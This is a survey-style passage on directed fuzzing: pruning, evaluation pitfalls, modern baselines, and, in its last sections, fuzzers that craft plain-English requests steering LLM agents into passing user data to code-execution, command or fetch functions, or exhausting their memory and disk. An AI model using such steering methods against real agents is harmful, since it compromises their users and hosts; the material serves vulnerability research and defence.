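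Lau tested FGo with p = 0.1 on four crashes in LibMing, with seven runs of up to six hours each. FGo was 1.4 and 4.6 times as fast as AFLGo on two crashes, but on the third it took 55 minutes, compared with 11 for AFLGo, and failed in one run. Neither fuzzer found the fourth. Lau reports an average improvement of 106%, which is the mean of the three speedups. The average times for those three crashes add up to about 151 minutes for FGo and 158 for AFLGo.

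### Shared code and many targets

Pruning can also remove too little. In programs written in the Rust language, almost all code calls the same standard library functions. One of them, "drop", releases memory when the program no longer needs a value. If the target is inside "drop", working backwards from it leads to every place that calls it, so nearly the whole program seems relevant. *RustGo* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which existing methods failed to prune 51% of what they should have.

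When a target is in a library, the fuzzer RustGo moves the target to the place in the program's own code that calls it. For some bugs, such as use-after-free, RustGo also prunes paths that lack the required sequence of events. It doesn't apply this test when the target uses a raw pointer (one that Rust's safety rules don't check), because other kinds of memory error are then possible.

Having several targets also weakens pruning, because a fuzzer with a single set of checks has to keep all code that leads to any target. RustGo makes a separate map of allowed blocks for each target and switches maps as it moves between targets. Each target also has its own seeds and coverage record, so easy targets don't crowd out hard ones. In tests on 13 programs, RustGo pruned an average of 78.49% of the irrelevant code per target, and Yu and colleagues report that it was 2.09 to 5.08 times as fast as eight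 other fuzzers. The speedups reflect the whole tool, including its method of choosing targets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from pruning.

### When pruning costs more than it saves

Preparation time matters most for bugs that are easy to find. Beacon reproduced one Binutils bug in 82 seconds, less than four minutes faster than AFLGo, which took 306. On other Binutils bugs, Beacon's analysis alone took more than half an hour. For one bug in "xmllint", Beacon cut the fuzzing time from about two hours to ten minutes but needed an hour and a half of analysis first. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it could not finish analyzing OpenSSL or PHP within 24 hours.

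The checks that Beacon inserts also take time. Huang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 5.7% and a maximum of 9.8%. In three of the seven tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Beacon ran only four to eight inputs a second, while SieveFuzz ran between 147 and 793. They attribute the gap to Beacon's checks, but a slowdown of that size is hard to reconcile with 5.7%, so something else may have gone wrong in those programs.

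SieveFuzz avoids most of this overhead, since its first analysis took 59 milliseconds on average. But it can't prune much when most functions lead to the target. In the image tool "jasper", it blocked only 8% of functions and found the bug in six of ten runs, while Beacon, which can prune inside functions, found it in all ten.

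## Judging whether direction saved time

The usual measure of a directed fuzzer is its time to exposure, the time from the start of a test campaign until the fuzzer triggers the targeted bug. Researchers must make several choices when measuring it, and each can change which fuzzer looks fastest. In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (2024), Kim, Choi and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by running AFLGo, Beacon, WindRanger, SelectFuzz and DAFL on 12 known bugs, six in cxxfilt and six in swftophp. Each fuzzer got 160 runs of up to 24 hours per bug, and the whole study used about 30 years of processor time. Most of the researchers had also built DAFL, which does well in some of their tests and badly in others.

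### Which line and which crash

Papers often identify a bug only by its CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue of security holes. Of the 12 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed that used such bugs, six gave no further details. But one number can cover more than one fault. Under CVE-2016-4492, "cxxfilt" reads a number that may be negative and uses it as a position in a table, and it does this in two places. Either place is a reasonable target. These are the median times to exposure in seconds:

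| Fuzzer | Aimed at the first place | Aimed at the second place |
|---|---|---|
| AFLGo | 373 | 332 |
| Beacon | 333 | 499 |
| WindRanger | 2,460 | 339 |
| SelectFuzz | 432 | 581 |
| DAFL | 787 | 149 |

Beacon is the fastest with the first target and fourth with the second, while DAFL goes from fourth to first.

Even for a single fault, the target can be either the line that crashes or the line that causes the crash. Another "cxxfilt" bug crashes inside a function with eight callers, only one of which passes it a bad value. WindRanger's median time was 243 seconds with the crashing line as the target and 98 seconds with the faulty call as the target, while Beacon's hardly changed.

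After each run, researchers must decide which crashes count as the target bug, a step called crash triage. One method compares the location of the crash with the one in the original bug report, but this can be too strict. One "swftophp" bug runs past the end of a table and can crash on any of several lines, depending on how memory is laid out, but the report lists only one. When Kim and colleagues counted only crashes at that line, the median times ranged from 487 to 1,777 seconds. Counting crashes at all the lines lowered the range to 93 to 200 seconds and moved DAFL from third place to first.

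Another method is to rerun the crashing input on a patched version of the program. If the patched version doesn't crash, the input counts as having triggered the bug. This gives wrong results when the patch is incomplete. The developers' first fix for CVE-2016-4491, an endless recursion in "cxxfilt", stopped only some of the crashes. When this patch was used as the test, DAFL appeared to find the bug in 63 of 160 runs and the other four fuzzers in 8 to 16. With the complete patch, DAFL did worst, finding the bug in 71 runs, while the other four found it in at least 158. The incomplete patch may help explain why AFLGo and AFL both averaged around six hours on this bug in Böhme and colleagues' experiments, which also used patches to sort crashes. AFLGo's median with the complete patch was 23 minutes.

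Only five of the 14 papers in the review described their triage in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Kim and colleagues recommend benchmarks with a built-in check for each bug, such as Magma's canaries.

### Preparation and repetition

Many papers leave out the time a fuzzer spends analysing the program before its first run. On one "cxxfilt" bug, AFLGo and Beacon had similar median fuzzing times, 226 and 248 seconds. With the analysis included, AFLGo took 429 seconds and Beacon 4,881. On a "swftophp" bug, the analysis gave Beacon the advantage, with a total of 264 seconds against AFLGo's 601. Researchers sometimes treat the analysis as a one-time step, but the fuzzer usually has to repeat it when the code or the target changes.

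Fuzzing times also vary enormously between runs. On CVE-2016-4492, AFLGo's fastest run took five seconds and its median run about six minutes, but two of its 160 runs found nothing in 24 hours. The papers in the review used an average of 16 runs per bug, and half used ten or fewer.

To test whether ten runs are enough, Kim and colleagues took a bug that every fuzzer found in every run and divided the 160 runs into groups of ten, treating each group as a separate study. The ranking of AFLGo, Beacon and SelectFuzz changed drastically from group to group. The medians still varied a lot between groups of 20, so they recommend using more than 20 runs. By this standard, many published speedups come from too few runs to be reliable. The main results for DeepGo and SelectFuzz, for example, come from five runs per target.

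### Runs that time out

When a run reaches its time limit without finding the bug, the researchers know only that the bug would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a result censored. Suppose two fuzzers each get five runs of up to 24 hours:

```
fuzzer A:  1, 1 and 2 hours; two runs find nothing
fuzzer B:  4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours
```

Without the failures, A averages 1.3 hours and B averages 6. Counting each failure as 24 hours raises A's average to 10.4 hours, so B looks faster. With a ten-hour limit instead, A's average would be 4.8 hours and A would look faster again, so the ranking depends on the time limit.

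Survival analysis avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it to compare how long patients live, when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. For fuzzers, it tracks the share of runs that have not yet found the bug:

| Time | A's runs still searching | B's runs still searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 40% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 40% |
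| 8 hours | 40% | 0% |

A plot of these shares is a Kaplan-Meier curve. The median survival time is the point where the share falls to half or less, which is 2 hours for A and 6 hours for B. If fewer than half of the runs succeed, there is no median. The table also shows that A suits a tester with two hours and B suits one with eight.

The log-rank test checks whether two such curves differ by more than chance. Each time a run succeeds, the test calculates A's fair share, which is the number of successes expected from A if both fuzzers were equally good. After one hour, two of the ten runs succeed. Half of the ten are A's, so its fair share is one success. When B's first run succeeds at four hours, A has two of the seven remaining runs, so its fair share is 2/7. Over the whole experiment, A's fair shares add up to about 3.6 successes, and A had 3. A's early lead and later failures cancel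 out, so the test finds no clear difference.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real fuzzers. On one "swftophp" bug, DAFL's median time was 703 seconds and AFLGo's was 1,066, but DAFL failed in 17 of 160 runs and AFLGo in only one. Papers on directed fuzzing mostly use the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all runs by time and so needs a time for the failed ones. With each failed run entered as 24 hours, this test showed DAFL to be significantly faster (p = 0.014), but the log-rank test showed no significant difference (p > 0.5).

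Kim and colleagues prefer the log-rank test because it can handle censored runs, but it is weak when the two curves cross, as they do here. The Mann-Whitney test compares which fuzzer would more often finish first if one run of each were picked at random, while the log-rank test gives more weight to failures late in the experiment. Neither p-value shows that DAFL was usually faster but less reliable. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the time of every run in order, which makes this easy to see.

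### Old policies on a modern fuzzer

Kim and colleagues compared directed fuzzers only with each other. *LibAFLGo* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether direction still helps when the underlying fuzzer is modern.

Most directed fuzzers extend AFL or AFLGo, and neither has had a significant update for several years. Undirected fuzzers have improved a lot in that time. AFL++ and LibAFL, a library for building fuzzers, can use CmpLog, which records the values that a program compares. If the program compares four bytes of the input with "bad!", the fuzzer copies "bad!" into those bytes, so it quickly passes exact-value checks that random mutation almost never passes. A second technique, MOpt, learns during the campaign which kinds of mutation produce useful inputs.

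Modern fuzzers also run more inputs per second. AFL creates a new copy of the program's process for every input, whereas LibAFL can call the code under test repeatedly inside one process. All 12 directed fuzzers that Geretto and colleagues reviewed use the slower method, which can make the overhead of direction look small. An extra tenth of a millisecond for recording distances would add 10% to a run that takes a millisecond, but would double the time of a run that takes a tenth of a millisecond. The faster method also rules out pruning, because ending a run partway through can leave the process in a state that spoils the next run.

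Geretto and colleagues rebuilt the policies of AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL on top of LibAFL as LibAFLGo, LibHawkeye and LibDAFL. They used the same tool for every policy that needed pointer analysis. They then compared these three fuzzers and the original Beacon with plain LibAFL.

The bugs came from Magma, which puts known bugs back into newer versions of real programs. Magma began with 118 bugs in seven projects, according to *The Impact of Magma* (2026), and had 138 in nine by the time of this experiment. A fuzzer tests a library through a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the library, and a given harness can't reach many of the bugs. To find the reachable ones, Geretto and colleagues ran LibAFL ten times, for seven days each time. This left 40 pairs of a harness and a bug. They then ran every fuzzer 16 times, for up to 24 hours each time, on each pair it could build. The reported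 times include the build.

LibAFLGo was significantly faster than LibAFL on one pair and significantly slower on six. In about half of the six, both fuzzers found the bug so quickly that LibAFLGo's slightly longer build accounted for the difference, as with one bug that took LibAFL 27 seconds and LibAFLGo 30. The slowdown was much larger on two bugs, with the median time rising from 25 minutes to two and a half hours on one in the audio library libsndfile and from 5.3 to 8.5 hours on one in OpenSSL. Geretto and colleagues suspect that AFLGo's distance measure misdirected the search in these two cases. The single win is weak evidence that direction saves time, since chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in about 30 testable comparisons.

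None of the other directed fuzzers beat LibAFL overall either. Compared with each other, the oldest policy did best. LibAFLGo significantly outperformed LibHawkeye on nine pairs and lost on two, and it outperformed LibDAFL on five and lost on three. Geretto and colleagues mainly blame the newer policies' build times, which include the analysis:

| Bug in | LibAFL | LibAFLGo | LibHawkeye | LibDAFL | Beacon |
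|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng (PNG001) | 17 s | 20 s | 22 s | 28 s | 92 s |
| libsndfile (SND001) | 53 s | 53 s | 76 s | 74 s | 7.1 min |
| SQLite (SQL002) | 37 s | 72 s | 2.1 h | 9.2 min | 94 min |
| Poppler (PDF010) | 63 s | 78 s | 61 min | 14 min | 11 h |
| OpenSSL (SSL001) | 14 s | 52 s | 2.1 h | 44 min | 40 h |
| PHP (PHP004) | 2.5 min | 6.0 min | failed | 3.9 h | failed |

LibAFL found the SQLite bug in three minutes, while LibHawkeye took 2.2 hours, almost all of it preparation. Preparation was hardest for Beacon, which needed 35 to 40 hours to build OpenSSL for three of the bugs and could not build it at all for others. Even with build times excluded, Beacon was faster than LibAFL on only one bug and significantly slower on four, although running without AddressSanitizer should have made it faster.

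Build time doesn't explain all of the failures. LibDAFL never found 12 bugs that LibAFL found at least once, including five that LibAFL found in every run. Restricting coverage feedback to relevant code made DAFL fast in its own tests, but here it may have caused the fuzzer to discard seeds that the search needed. The rebuilt version may also be at fault, since it only approximates DAFL's original data-flow analysis.

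### Where direction helped

Direction did produce some large gains. LibDAFL found one bug in Poppler, a PDF library, in every run, with a median time of 14 minutes, of which only about 20 seconds was fuzzing. LibAFL found the same bug in half of its runs, with a median of 20 hours. On the libsndfile bug where AFLGo's distance did so badly, LibHawkeye took 2.3 minutes and LibAFL took 25. LibHawkeye also found another Poppler bug in seven of 16 runs, compared with two for LibAFL. Geretto and colleagues credit the pointer analysis for this, because Poppler is written in C++ and probably makes many indirect calls.

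Direction works better on small programs because the analysis finishes quickly. All three of LibDAFL's significant wins over LibAFLGo were in libsndfile, which takes about a minute to build. The compiled programs in DAFL's own tests had a median size of 2.4 megabytes, compared with 22.4 megabytes in Magma. DAFL's good results in its own paper and its poor results here may therefore both be correct.

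Direction should also help more with bugs that are hard to reach, since they leave more time to save. In 16 of the 40 pairs, LibAFL's median time was five minutes or less, so even perfect direction could have saved very little. LibAFL found ten bugs only with difficulty, either missing them in most runs or taking a median of more than an hour. AFLGo's policy showed no consistent advantage on these bugs. LibAFLGo did better than LibAFL on four and worse on six. Its largest gain was on an OpenSSL bug, where it cut the median from 9.9 hours to 2.1, but the difference was apparently not statistically significant.

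The choice of bugs may have led the experiment to understate how much time direction saves. Every bug had to be one that LibAFL could reach in a seven-day run. Geretto and colleagues argue that this is sound because a directed fuzzer only changes priorities, and an undirected one would eventually reach the same code. But the rule excluded bugs that would take an undirected fuzzer a month, and direction could save the most time on those.

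Testing one bug at a time hides an advantage of undirected fuzzing. LibAFL can look for every bug in a program in one campaign, without a new build for each target. A directed fuzzer might have to repeat its analysis 20 times to check 20 static-analysis warnings.

### Ten-minute tests

Many software projects use continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests the program after each change. Directed fuzzing looks well suited to this because the changed lines are obvious targets, but developers want results within about ten minutes, which leaves little time for preparation.

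Sharma, Cadar and Metzman (2024), in *Effective Fuzzing within CI/CD Pipelines (Registered Report)*, found that AFLGo took 34 minutes just to compute distances for "objdump", a tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. Counting steps inside functions used up 31 of those minutes. Their fuzzer, PaZZER, leaves out the steps and counts only calls between functions. They compared the two on four known crashes, with 20 runs each. The times are in seconds:

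| Program | AFLGo: distances | AFLGo: fuzzing | PaZZER: distances | PaZZER: fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giflib | 33 | 89 | 1 | 108 |
| jasper | 183 | 62 | 2 | 66 |
| LibMing | 194 | 176 | 2 | 192 |
| objdump | 2,020 | 243 | 154 | 284 |

PaZZER was 1.1 to 5.2 times as fast overall, although its fuzzing alone took 6% to 21% longer. The steps inside functions may therefore help a little, but on these programs they take more time than they save. PaZZER can also update the previous version's distances instead of recalculating them all. After the researchers added one function call to "objdump", the update took 14 seconds instead of 154.

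A better implementation might solve much of the problem without dropping the steps. AFLGo computes its distances with external scripts and temporary files. Geretto and colleagues moved this calculation into the final stage of compilation and kept everything in memory. Their longest LibAFLGo build, for PHP, took six minutes. Sharma and colleagues' preliminary tests also didn't include an undirected fuzzer, so they show that AFLGo's method can fit into ten minutes but not that it is worth using in that time.

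Huang and Lemieux (2024), in *Directed or Undirected*, designed an experiment to test whether direction saves time. They give directed and undirected fuzzers ten minutes on Magma programs, each containing a single bug. The fuzzers start from a saturated corpus, a collection of seeds from earlier fuzzing that has largely stopped finding new code, which is realistic for a project that fuzzes its code regularly. Starting there could also help AFLGo, which normally spends the early part of a campaign exploring. Magma's patches point to the bug more precisely than a typical code change would, so the researchers also add irrelevant lines to the targets to see how much this hurts the directed fuzzers. Their report gives preliminary results for only a small subset of the benchmarks, so it does not settle whether direction helps within ten minutes.

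### An agent that reads the code

A language model can direct a search without using distance. In *PBFuzz*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a program's source code, works out what an input must contain to trigger a given bug, and writes a small generator for such inputs.

The main example is a bug in libxml2. The library writes a description of an XML element's permitted contents into a 5,000-byte buffer. It checks how much space is left, adds the element's prefix, and then adds its name without updating the length. To overflow the buffer, a file needs about ten levels of nested elements with prefixes and names of roughly 70 characters each. Magma's starting seeds already reach the faulty code, so distance to that code gives a fuzzer no guidance. AFL++ took about 20 hours to trigger the bug and succeeded in six of ten runs.

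An ordinary coding agent using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 understood the bug but wrote long, flat lists of elements instead of nested ones. It gave up after 15 attempts. PBFuzz used the same model with a more structured procedure:

1. The agent reads the code and writes down the conditions for reaching the faulty line and for triggering the bug.
2. It writes a generator with adjustable parameters, in this case the nesting depth and the length of the names.
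3. A conventional program tries many parameter values, which is far faster than having the model write each file.
4. If nothing works, the agent uses a debugger to see where the runs turned away from the target, or which values were wrong when they reached it. It then revises the conditions.

The agent also keeps a record of its findings so it doesn't go back to ideas it has ruled out. For the libxml2 bug, PBFuzz generated 156 files. Nineteen reached the faulty code and five triggered the bug.

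Across all of Magma, PBFuzz triggered 57 bugs with one attempt of up to 30 minutes per target. AFL++ with CmpLog triggered 49 and AFLGo 41, each with ten runs of 24 hours. PBFuzz's median time to exposure was 339 seconds, compared with 8,680 for AFL++ with CmpLog. The model cost an average of $1.83 per bug, ranging from about $1 in OpenSSL to $3.55 in libtiff.

PBFuzz found 17 bugs that no other fuzzer in the comparison found. One of them, in SQLite, requires a query with enough conditions to fill an array. Each extra condition fills another slot but doesn't reach new code or reduce the distance to the target, so ordinary fuzzers discard the longer query. Another bug, in Poppler, requires a 19-digit number written in decimal. Fuzzers often try very large numbers, but they insert them in binary, which the PDF parser can't read as a number.

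The harnesses that the other fuzzers used could not reach six of the 17 bugs. PBFuzz found a different way into the program for five of them, and for the sixth it wrote a new harness that calls the faulty OpenSSL function directly. Zeng and colleagues reasonably argue that this is a useful skill in practice. But it makes the comparison uneven, and without these six bugs PBFuzz's lead over AFL++ shrinks to 51 bugs against 49.

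The speed comparison is flawed too, because each fuzzer's median covers only the bugs it triggered, so the two medians come from different sets of bugs. PBFuzz's times also appear to exclude its initial analysis of the program. Its time for one PHP bug is 3.9 minutes, but the analysis takes 10 to 20 minutes for PHP, and one to five hours for OpenSSL.

The agent may also have had more information than the fuzzers. Magma's canaries are in the source code, and PBFuzz's procedure works backwards from the condition that defines the bug. In ordinary use, someone would have to write that condition first. The bugs are also public, so the model might have seen descriptions of them in training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the result, because models that had to produce an input in a single step triggered only 16 bugs.

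PBFuzz's results were fairly repeatable. Zeng and colleagues ran it ten times on 23 bugs that every fuzzer could find, and it found 18 of them every time. It is less useful for easy bugs. It took 6.7 minutes to find one libpng bug that AFL++, AFLGo and SelectFuzz each found within five seconds. AFL++ with CmpLog also triggered 11 bugs that PBFuzz missed. A tester could therefore run an undirected fuzzer for a few minutes first, then use PBFuzz to look for the remaining bugs.

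### Evaluations since LibAFLGo

Evaluations of many newer fuzzers still use the older comparisons. The fuzzer in *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* extends AFL, and its evaluation uses the same 41 bugs as DAFL's. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its fuzzer triggered 17 of 20 known bugs, while AFLGo and SelectFuzz triggered five each and Beacon triggered six. However, Geretto and colleagues' results suggest that beating these three tools is weak evidence that a fuzzer would beat a modern undirected one.

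No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the LibAFLGo experiment. The closest is *Rust and Go directed fuzzing with LibAFL-DiFuzz* (2026), which extends directed fuzzing to programs in those two languages and reports advantages over the undirected fuzzers afl.rs, cargo-fuzz and go-fuzz. This is evidence for direction on a LibAFL-based fuzzer, but the study used different programs and didn't test the same policies.

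The undirected baseline may not be improving quickly either. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) measured AFL++'s progress over the years in 645,000 processor-hours of experiments and found that its ability to explore new program behaviour had plateaued. A directed fuzzer built today would therefore probably face about the same competition as those Geretto and colleagues tested.

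## Steering agent software toward dangerous function calls

The software around an agent's model is ordinary code, often Python, and it contains the same kinds of sensitive functions as other programs. A calculator tool might run a formula as program code, and a download tool might fetch any address it receives. A directed fuzzer can target such a call, known as a sink, by searching for a plain-English request that makes the agent pass the user's data into it unchecked.

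### Sinks in agent code

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) searched 67 agent projects and found 23,866 sensitive operations in 65 of them. The analysis could trace an input to the operation in 41% of cases. It found a possible safeguard, such as a list of permitted values, in 13%.

Most of these operations are probably harmless. Cui gives the example of three tools that run a system command. One puts the agent's input into the command, another replaces the input with a fixed value first, and a third checks it against a list of permitted commands. A search for sinks alone can't distinguish them. Cui also reproduced the behaviour of 22 operations. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still awaiting disclosure, and safeguards protected the other 20. A fuzzer that aims at every sink will therefore spend most of its time on targets it can't exploit.

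### Why graph distance weakens

This is a simplified version of a real agent from *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025):

```
1  receive the user's request
2  ask the model which tool to use, and with what text
3  look up that tool by name and run it:
      plain search, web search, or search with a permission check
4  (permission check) stop unless the text contains a certain keyword
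5  (permission check) run part of the text as code
```

The target is line 5. Line 3 is an indirect call whose destination depends on the model's answer, so the call graph has no edge from line 3 to line 4, and no code before line 4 has a defined distance to the target.

Pointer analysis, which Hawkeye used to find missing calls in C programs, might add the arrow. But all three tools would then be one step from line 3, and the graph still wouldn't show which request leads to which tool. If one request makes the agent use the plain search and another makes it use the web search, both runs miss the target by the same number of steps. The first request is more useful, though, because adding a few words about permissions might change the model's choice.

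Coverage feedback has a similar problem. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that an agent's distinct behaviours come from the model, so the agent can do completely different things while running the same code. A fuzzer that keeps only requests reaching new code would discard many useful ones.

### How AgentFuzz searches

AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues' fuzzer, starts from a fixed list of sinks, including functions that run commands, evaluate code, query databases and fetch web addresses. It finds each place where the agent calls a sink and follows the call graph backwards from there, recording the names of the classes and functions on the way. In the example, the call chain ends at the permission-check tool because the graph has no caller for that tool.

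Developers usually name a tool after what it does, so AgentFuzz gives the call chain to a language model, which infers the tool's purpose from the names and writes a request that should make the agent use it. For a chain from "calculator" to a function that evaluates code, the request might be to work out a sum. AgentFuzz uses one such request as the first seed for each chain.

AgentFuzz runs each request, records which functions the agent called, and calculates a score:

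```
F = aS + bD − P

S: semantic score, from 0 to 10
D: 1 / distance to the sink, or 0 if the graph shows no route
P: 0.2 × times AgentFuzz has picked this seed
   + 0.1 × times it has picked this seed's call chain
a = b = 0.5
```

A language model assigns the semantic score by comparing the names of the functions that ran with those in the call chain. The distance is the shortest from any function call in the run, so a long run doesn't count against a seed as it does in AFLGo.

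Suppose three requests have these results in the example:

| Result of the request | S | D | F before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Plain search | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Permission check, stopped one step from the sink | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

The distance term can add at most about 0.5, the same as one point of the semantic score. AgentFuzz therefore ranks seeds almost entirely by the model's semantic score and uses distance mainly to break ties.

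The penalty keeps the search from getting stuck on one seed. These three requests share a call chain, so only the penalty for the seed itself can change their order. After eight picks, the best request has lost 1.6 points more than the plain-search request. The plain-search request then ranks first unless a newer request scores higher.

AgentFuzz makes one new request from the highest-scoring seed, runs it, adds it to the pool and chooses a seed again, so it has no power schedule in AFLGo's sense. Choosing again after every run suits agents because their runs are slow.

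### Changing the request

One of AgentFuzz's two mutators, the functionality mutator, is meant to make the agent choose a different tool. It prompts a language model to rewrite the request, using the functions that ran, the desired call chain and the results of earlier attempts.

The argument mutator handles runs that reach the right tool but fail a check inside it, such as the keyword check on line 4. It finds the first condition that sent the run the wrong way and uses concolic execution, which reruns the tool with real values while building formulas for the conditions. A constraint solver then finds a value that would pass the check. KATCH uses a similar method for patches, but here the solved value is a tool argument and the fuzzer controls only the request.

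AgentFuzz inserts the solved value into the request by replacing the longest piece of text that the request and the tool's argument share. For example, if the user asked for documents about "Agent" and the tool received "Agent", the fuzzer replaces that word in the request. This works only if the agent's model copies the text faithfully. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *VIPER-MCP* that models often reformat or rewrite values before passing them to a tool.

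Another language model chooses between the two mutators based on the score and the last condition the run reached. If the run has nothing in common with the known route to the sink, AgentFuzz prioritises the functionality mutator. When a run reaches the sink, the fuzzer puts a recognisable test value into the request. Instrumentation at the sink is the oracle and checks whether that value arrives.

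### The test on 20 agents

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, using GPT-4o both in the agents and in the fuzzer. AgentFuzz found 828 sinks and spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand.

They compared it with LLMSmith, an older tool that reports a vulnerability whenever static analysis finds a chain of calls from the user's input to a sink. LLMSmith found 10 of the same vulnerabilities, missed 25, and reported 332 false ones. Running the agent to confirm each result clearly removes many false alarms. The difference in vulnerabilities found is less informative, because 16 of the 25 misses came from LLMSmith's list of only three sink functions.

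AgentFuzz also missed some vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 83 sinks where it had found nothing. Users couldn't control the data in 78, safeguards protected four, and one was vulnerable. Exploiting that one took two separate messages, which AgentFuzz doesn't try. At that rate, it would have missed about ten vulnerabilities across all the sinks where it found nothing, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from one to about 50. The reported recall of 97% is probably too high because it counts only one miss.

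Liu and colleagues also report an average time to exposure of 121.8 minutes, which is the total time for all the sinks divided by the 34 vulnerabilities found. The total, 69 hours, is almost exactly five minutes for each of the 828 sinks. The average therefore measures the time spent testing whole agents per vulnerability found, and does not measure how quickly AgentFuzz triggers a vulnerability once it starts on the right sink.

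### Whether the score helped

To see which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues removed one at a time:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full AgentFuzz | 34 |
| Distance but no semantic score | 27 |
| Random choice of seeds | 26 |
| First requests only, no mutation | 25 |
| Ready-made requests as seeds | 19 |

Using the distance score alone found only one more vulnerability than random choice, probably because most unsuccessful runs never enter a function with a known route to the sink, so they all get a distance score of zero. The semantic score can still rank those runs, and adding it raised the total by seven. Liu and colleagues didn't test the semantic score alone, so distance may add nothing to it.

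Without any search, the model-written seeds found 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities. Mutating randomly chosen seeds raised this only to 26, while mutating seeds chosen by the full score raised it to 34. So directing the search seems to matter mainly for the few sinks that a well-written first request can't reach.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the score. It covers only 35 known vulnerabilities, and the full AgentFuzz had already found 34 of them. Suppose two equally good fuzzers each found a random 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. If the researchers counted only the first fuzzer's 30, the second would have found about 22 or 23 of them and would look much worse. Liu and colleagues also chose the score's weights by testing on some of the same agents, which favours the full version.

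They don't report repeated runs either. They set the models' temperature to zero, which makes the answers more consistent, but small differences such as 27 against 26 could still be due to chance.

Preparing the seeds took 39% of the total time, so the five-minute limit left an average of about three minutes per sink for the search, or only 12 requests if one run takes 15 seconds. The experiment can show that the full score finds more in that time, even with the time spent on scoring included. But it can't show whether random choice would catch up in an hour, or how much time the score saves on a given vulnerability. Answering those questions would require longer searches, repeated runs and a record of when each success occurred.

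A larger experiment gives some support for this kind of direction. It used tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard. Sun and colleagues' fuzzer, VIPER-MCP, replaces graph distance with two scores from 0 to 10, which a language model assigns from a record of the run. One measures whether the agent chose the right tool, and the other measures how far the user's value got toward the sink. The fuzzer adds the scores and subtracts penalties for repeated selection, much as AgentFuzz does. It also uses the two scores to decide whether to rewrite the whole request or only the value in it.

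VIPER-MCP succeeded on 120 of 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 77 when it chose seeds at random, and on 86 when it used only one kind of mutation. These gaps are much larger than AgentFuzz's. However, Sun and colleagues had found 67 of the 130 vulnerabilities with VIPER-MCP itself, so the same bias applies to about half the test. The other 63 came from public databases. The results don't separate the two groups, so all 43 of the extra successes over random seed selection could in principle come from the 67.

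### Resource exhaustion as the target

Reaching a sink does not always cause a failure right away. An agent that saves downloaded files can work normally for months and then stop responding when its disk is full. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, built AgentDoS to search for requests that use up an agent's memory or disk. It targets operations that store data, and its oracle checks whether the agent has stopped responding.

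How the fuzzer should search depends on how long the agent keeps the data. If the agent releases it after each answer, a single request has to exhaust the available resources. If the agent keeps it until the conversation ends, several requests in the same conversation can add up. Some data is never released, so it builds up across separate conversations. AgentDoS analyzes the code before fuzzing to determine how long the agent keeps the data, then sends its requests in one conversation or several accordingly. In a sample that the researchers checked, this analysis was correct 95.2% of the time.

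AgentDoS adds measured resource use to the score:

```
score = 0.5 × (1/distance + semantic score)
        + 0.5 × resource use
        − times AgentDoS has picked this seed

semantic score: up to 15
resource use:   increase in memory or disk use,
                as a percentage of the server's total
```

AgentDoS gives a request a resource score of 10 if it adds 400 megabytes on a server with 4 gigabytes of memory. It counts peak use during the run for data that the agent releases after each answer, and otherwise counts what remains afterwards. One mutator changes the request until the agent reaches the target operation, and another then tries to increase the resource use.

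With up to 20 minutes per operation, AgentDoS found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. Luo and colleagues also ran AgentFuzz with the same targets and oracle, and it found three of the 38 known vulnerabilities. The 35 misses were attributed to a lack of resource guidance. AgentFuzz missed five because it starts a new conversation for every request, so the data never built up. In the other 30, as with Heartbleed, its requests reached the operation but didn't trigger the fault, because they used too little memory or disk.

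Without mutation, AgentDoS found only 16 vulnerabilities. The first request mattered less than in AgentFuzz, since AgentDoS still found 31 when it started from ready-made seeds. It found 25 when it chose seeds at random, which suggests that choosing them by score helped. But the experiment didn't test the score with only resource use removed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring resource use.

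The reported recall of 94.7% is again uncertain. Luo and colleagues checked 103 operations that AgentDoS had not flagged and found two real vulnerabilities. If the other 1,900 or so unflagged operations are similar, AgentDoS missed around 40 vulnerabilities in total, more than it found.

### Chains of several tools

Some dangerous behaviour involves several tools. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it to a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they can run code from an untrusted website. A fuzzer that examines one tool at a time could miss this.

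*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from tools whose inputs can affect a sink. It connects two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one saves data the other can later read, as when one tool writes a file and another runs it.

These rules produce many chains that don't make sense as a task, so a language model removes them. For example, the rules can link a tool that summarises documents to one that creates a database index because both handle text, but few tasks would need them in that order. In 20 agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer found 199 tools with reachable sinks and 2,388 chains leading to them. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

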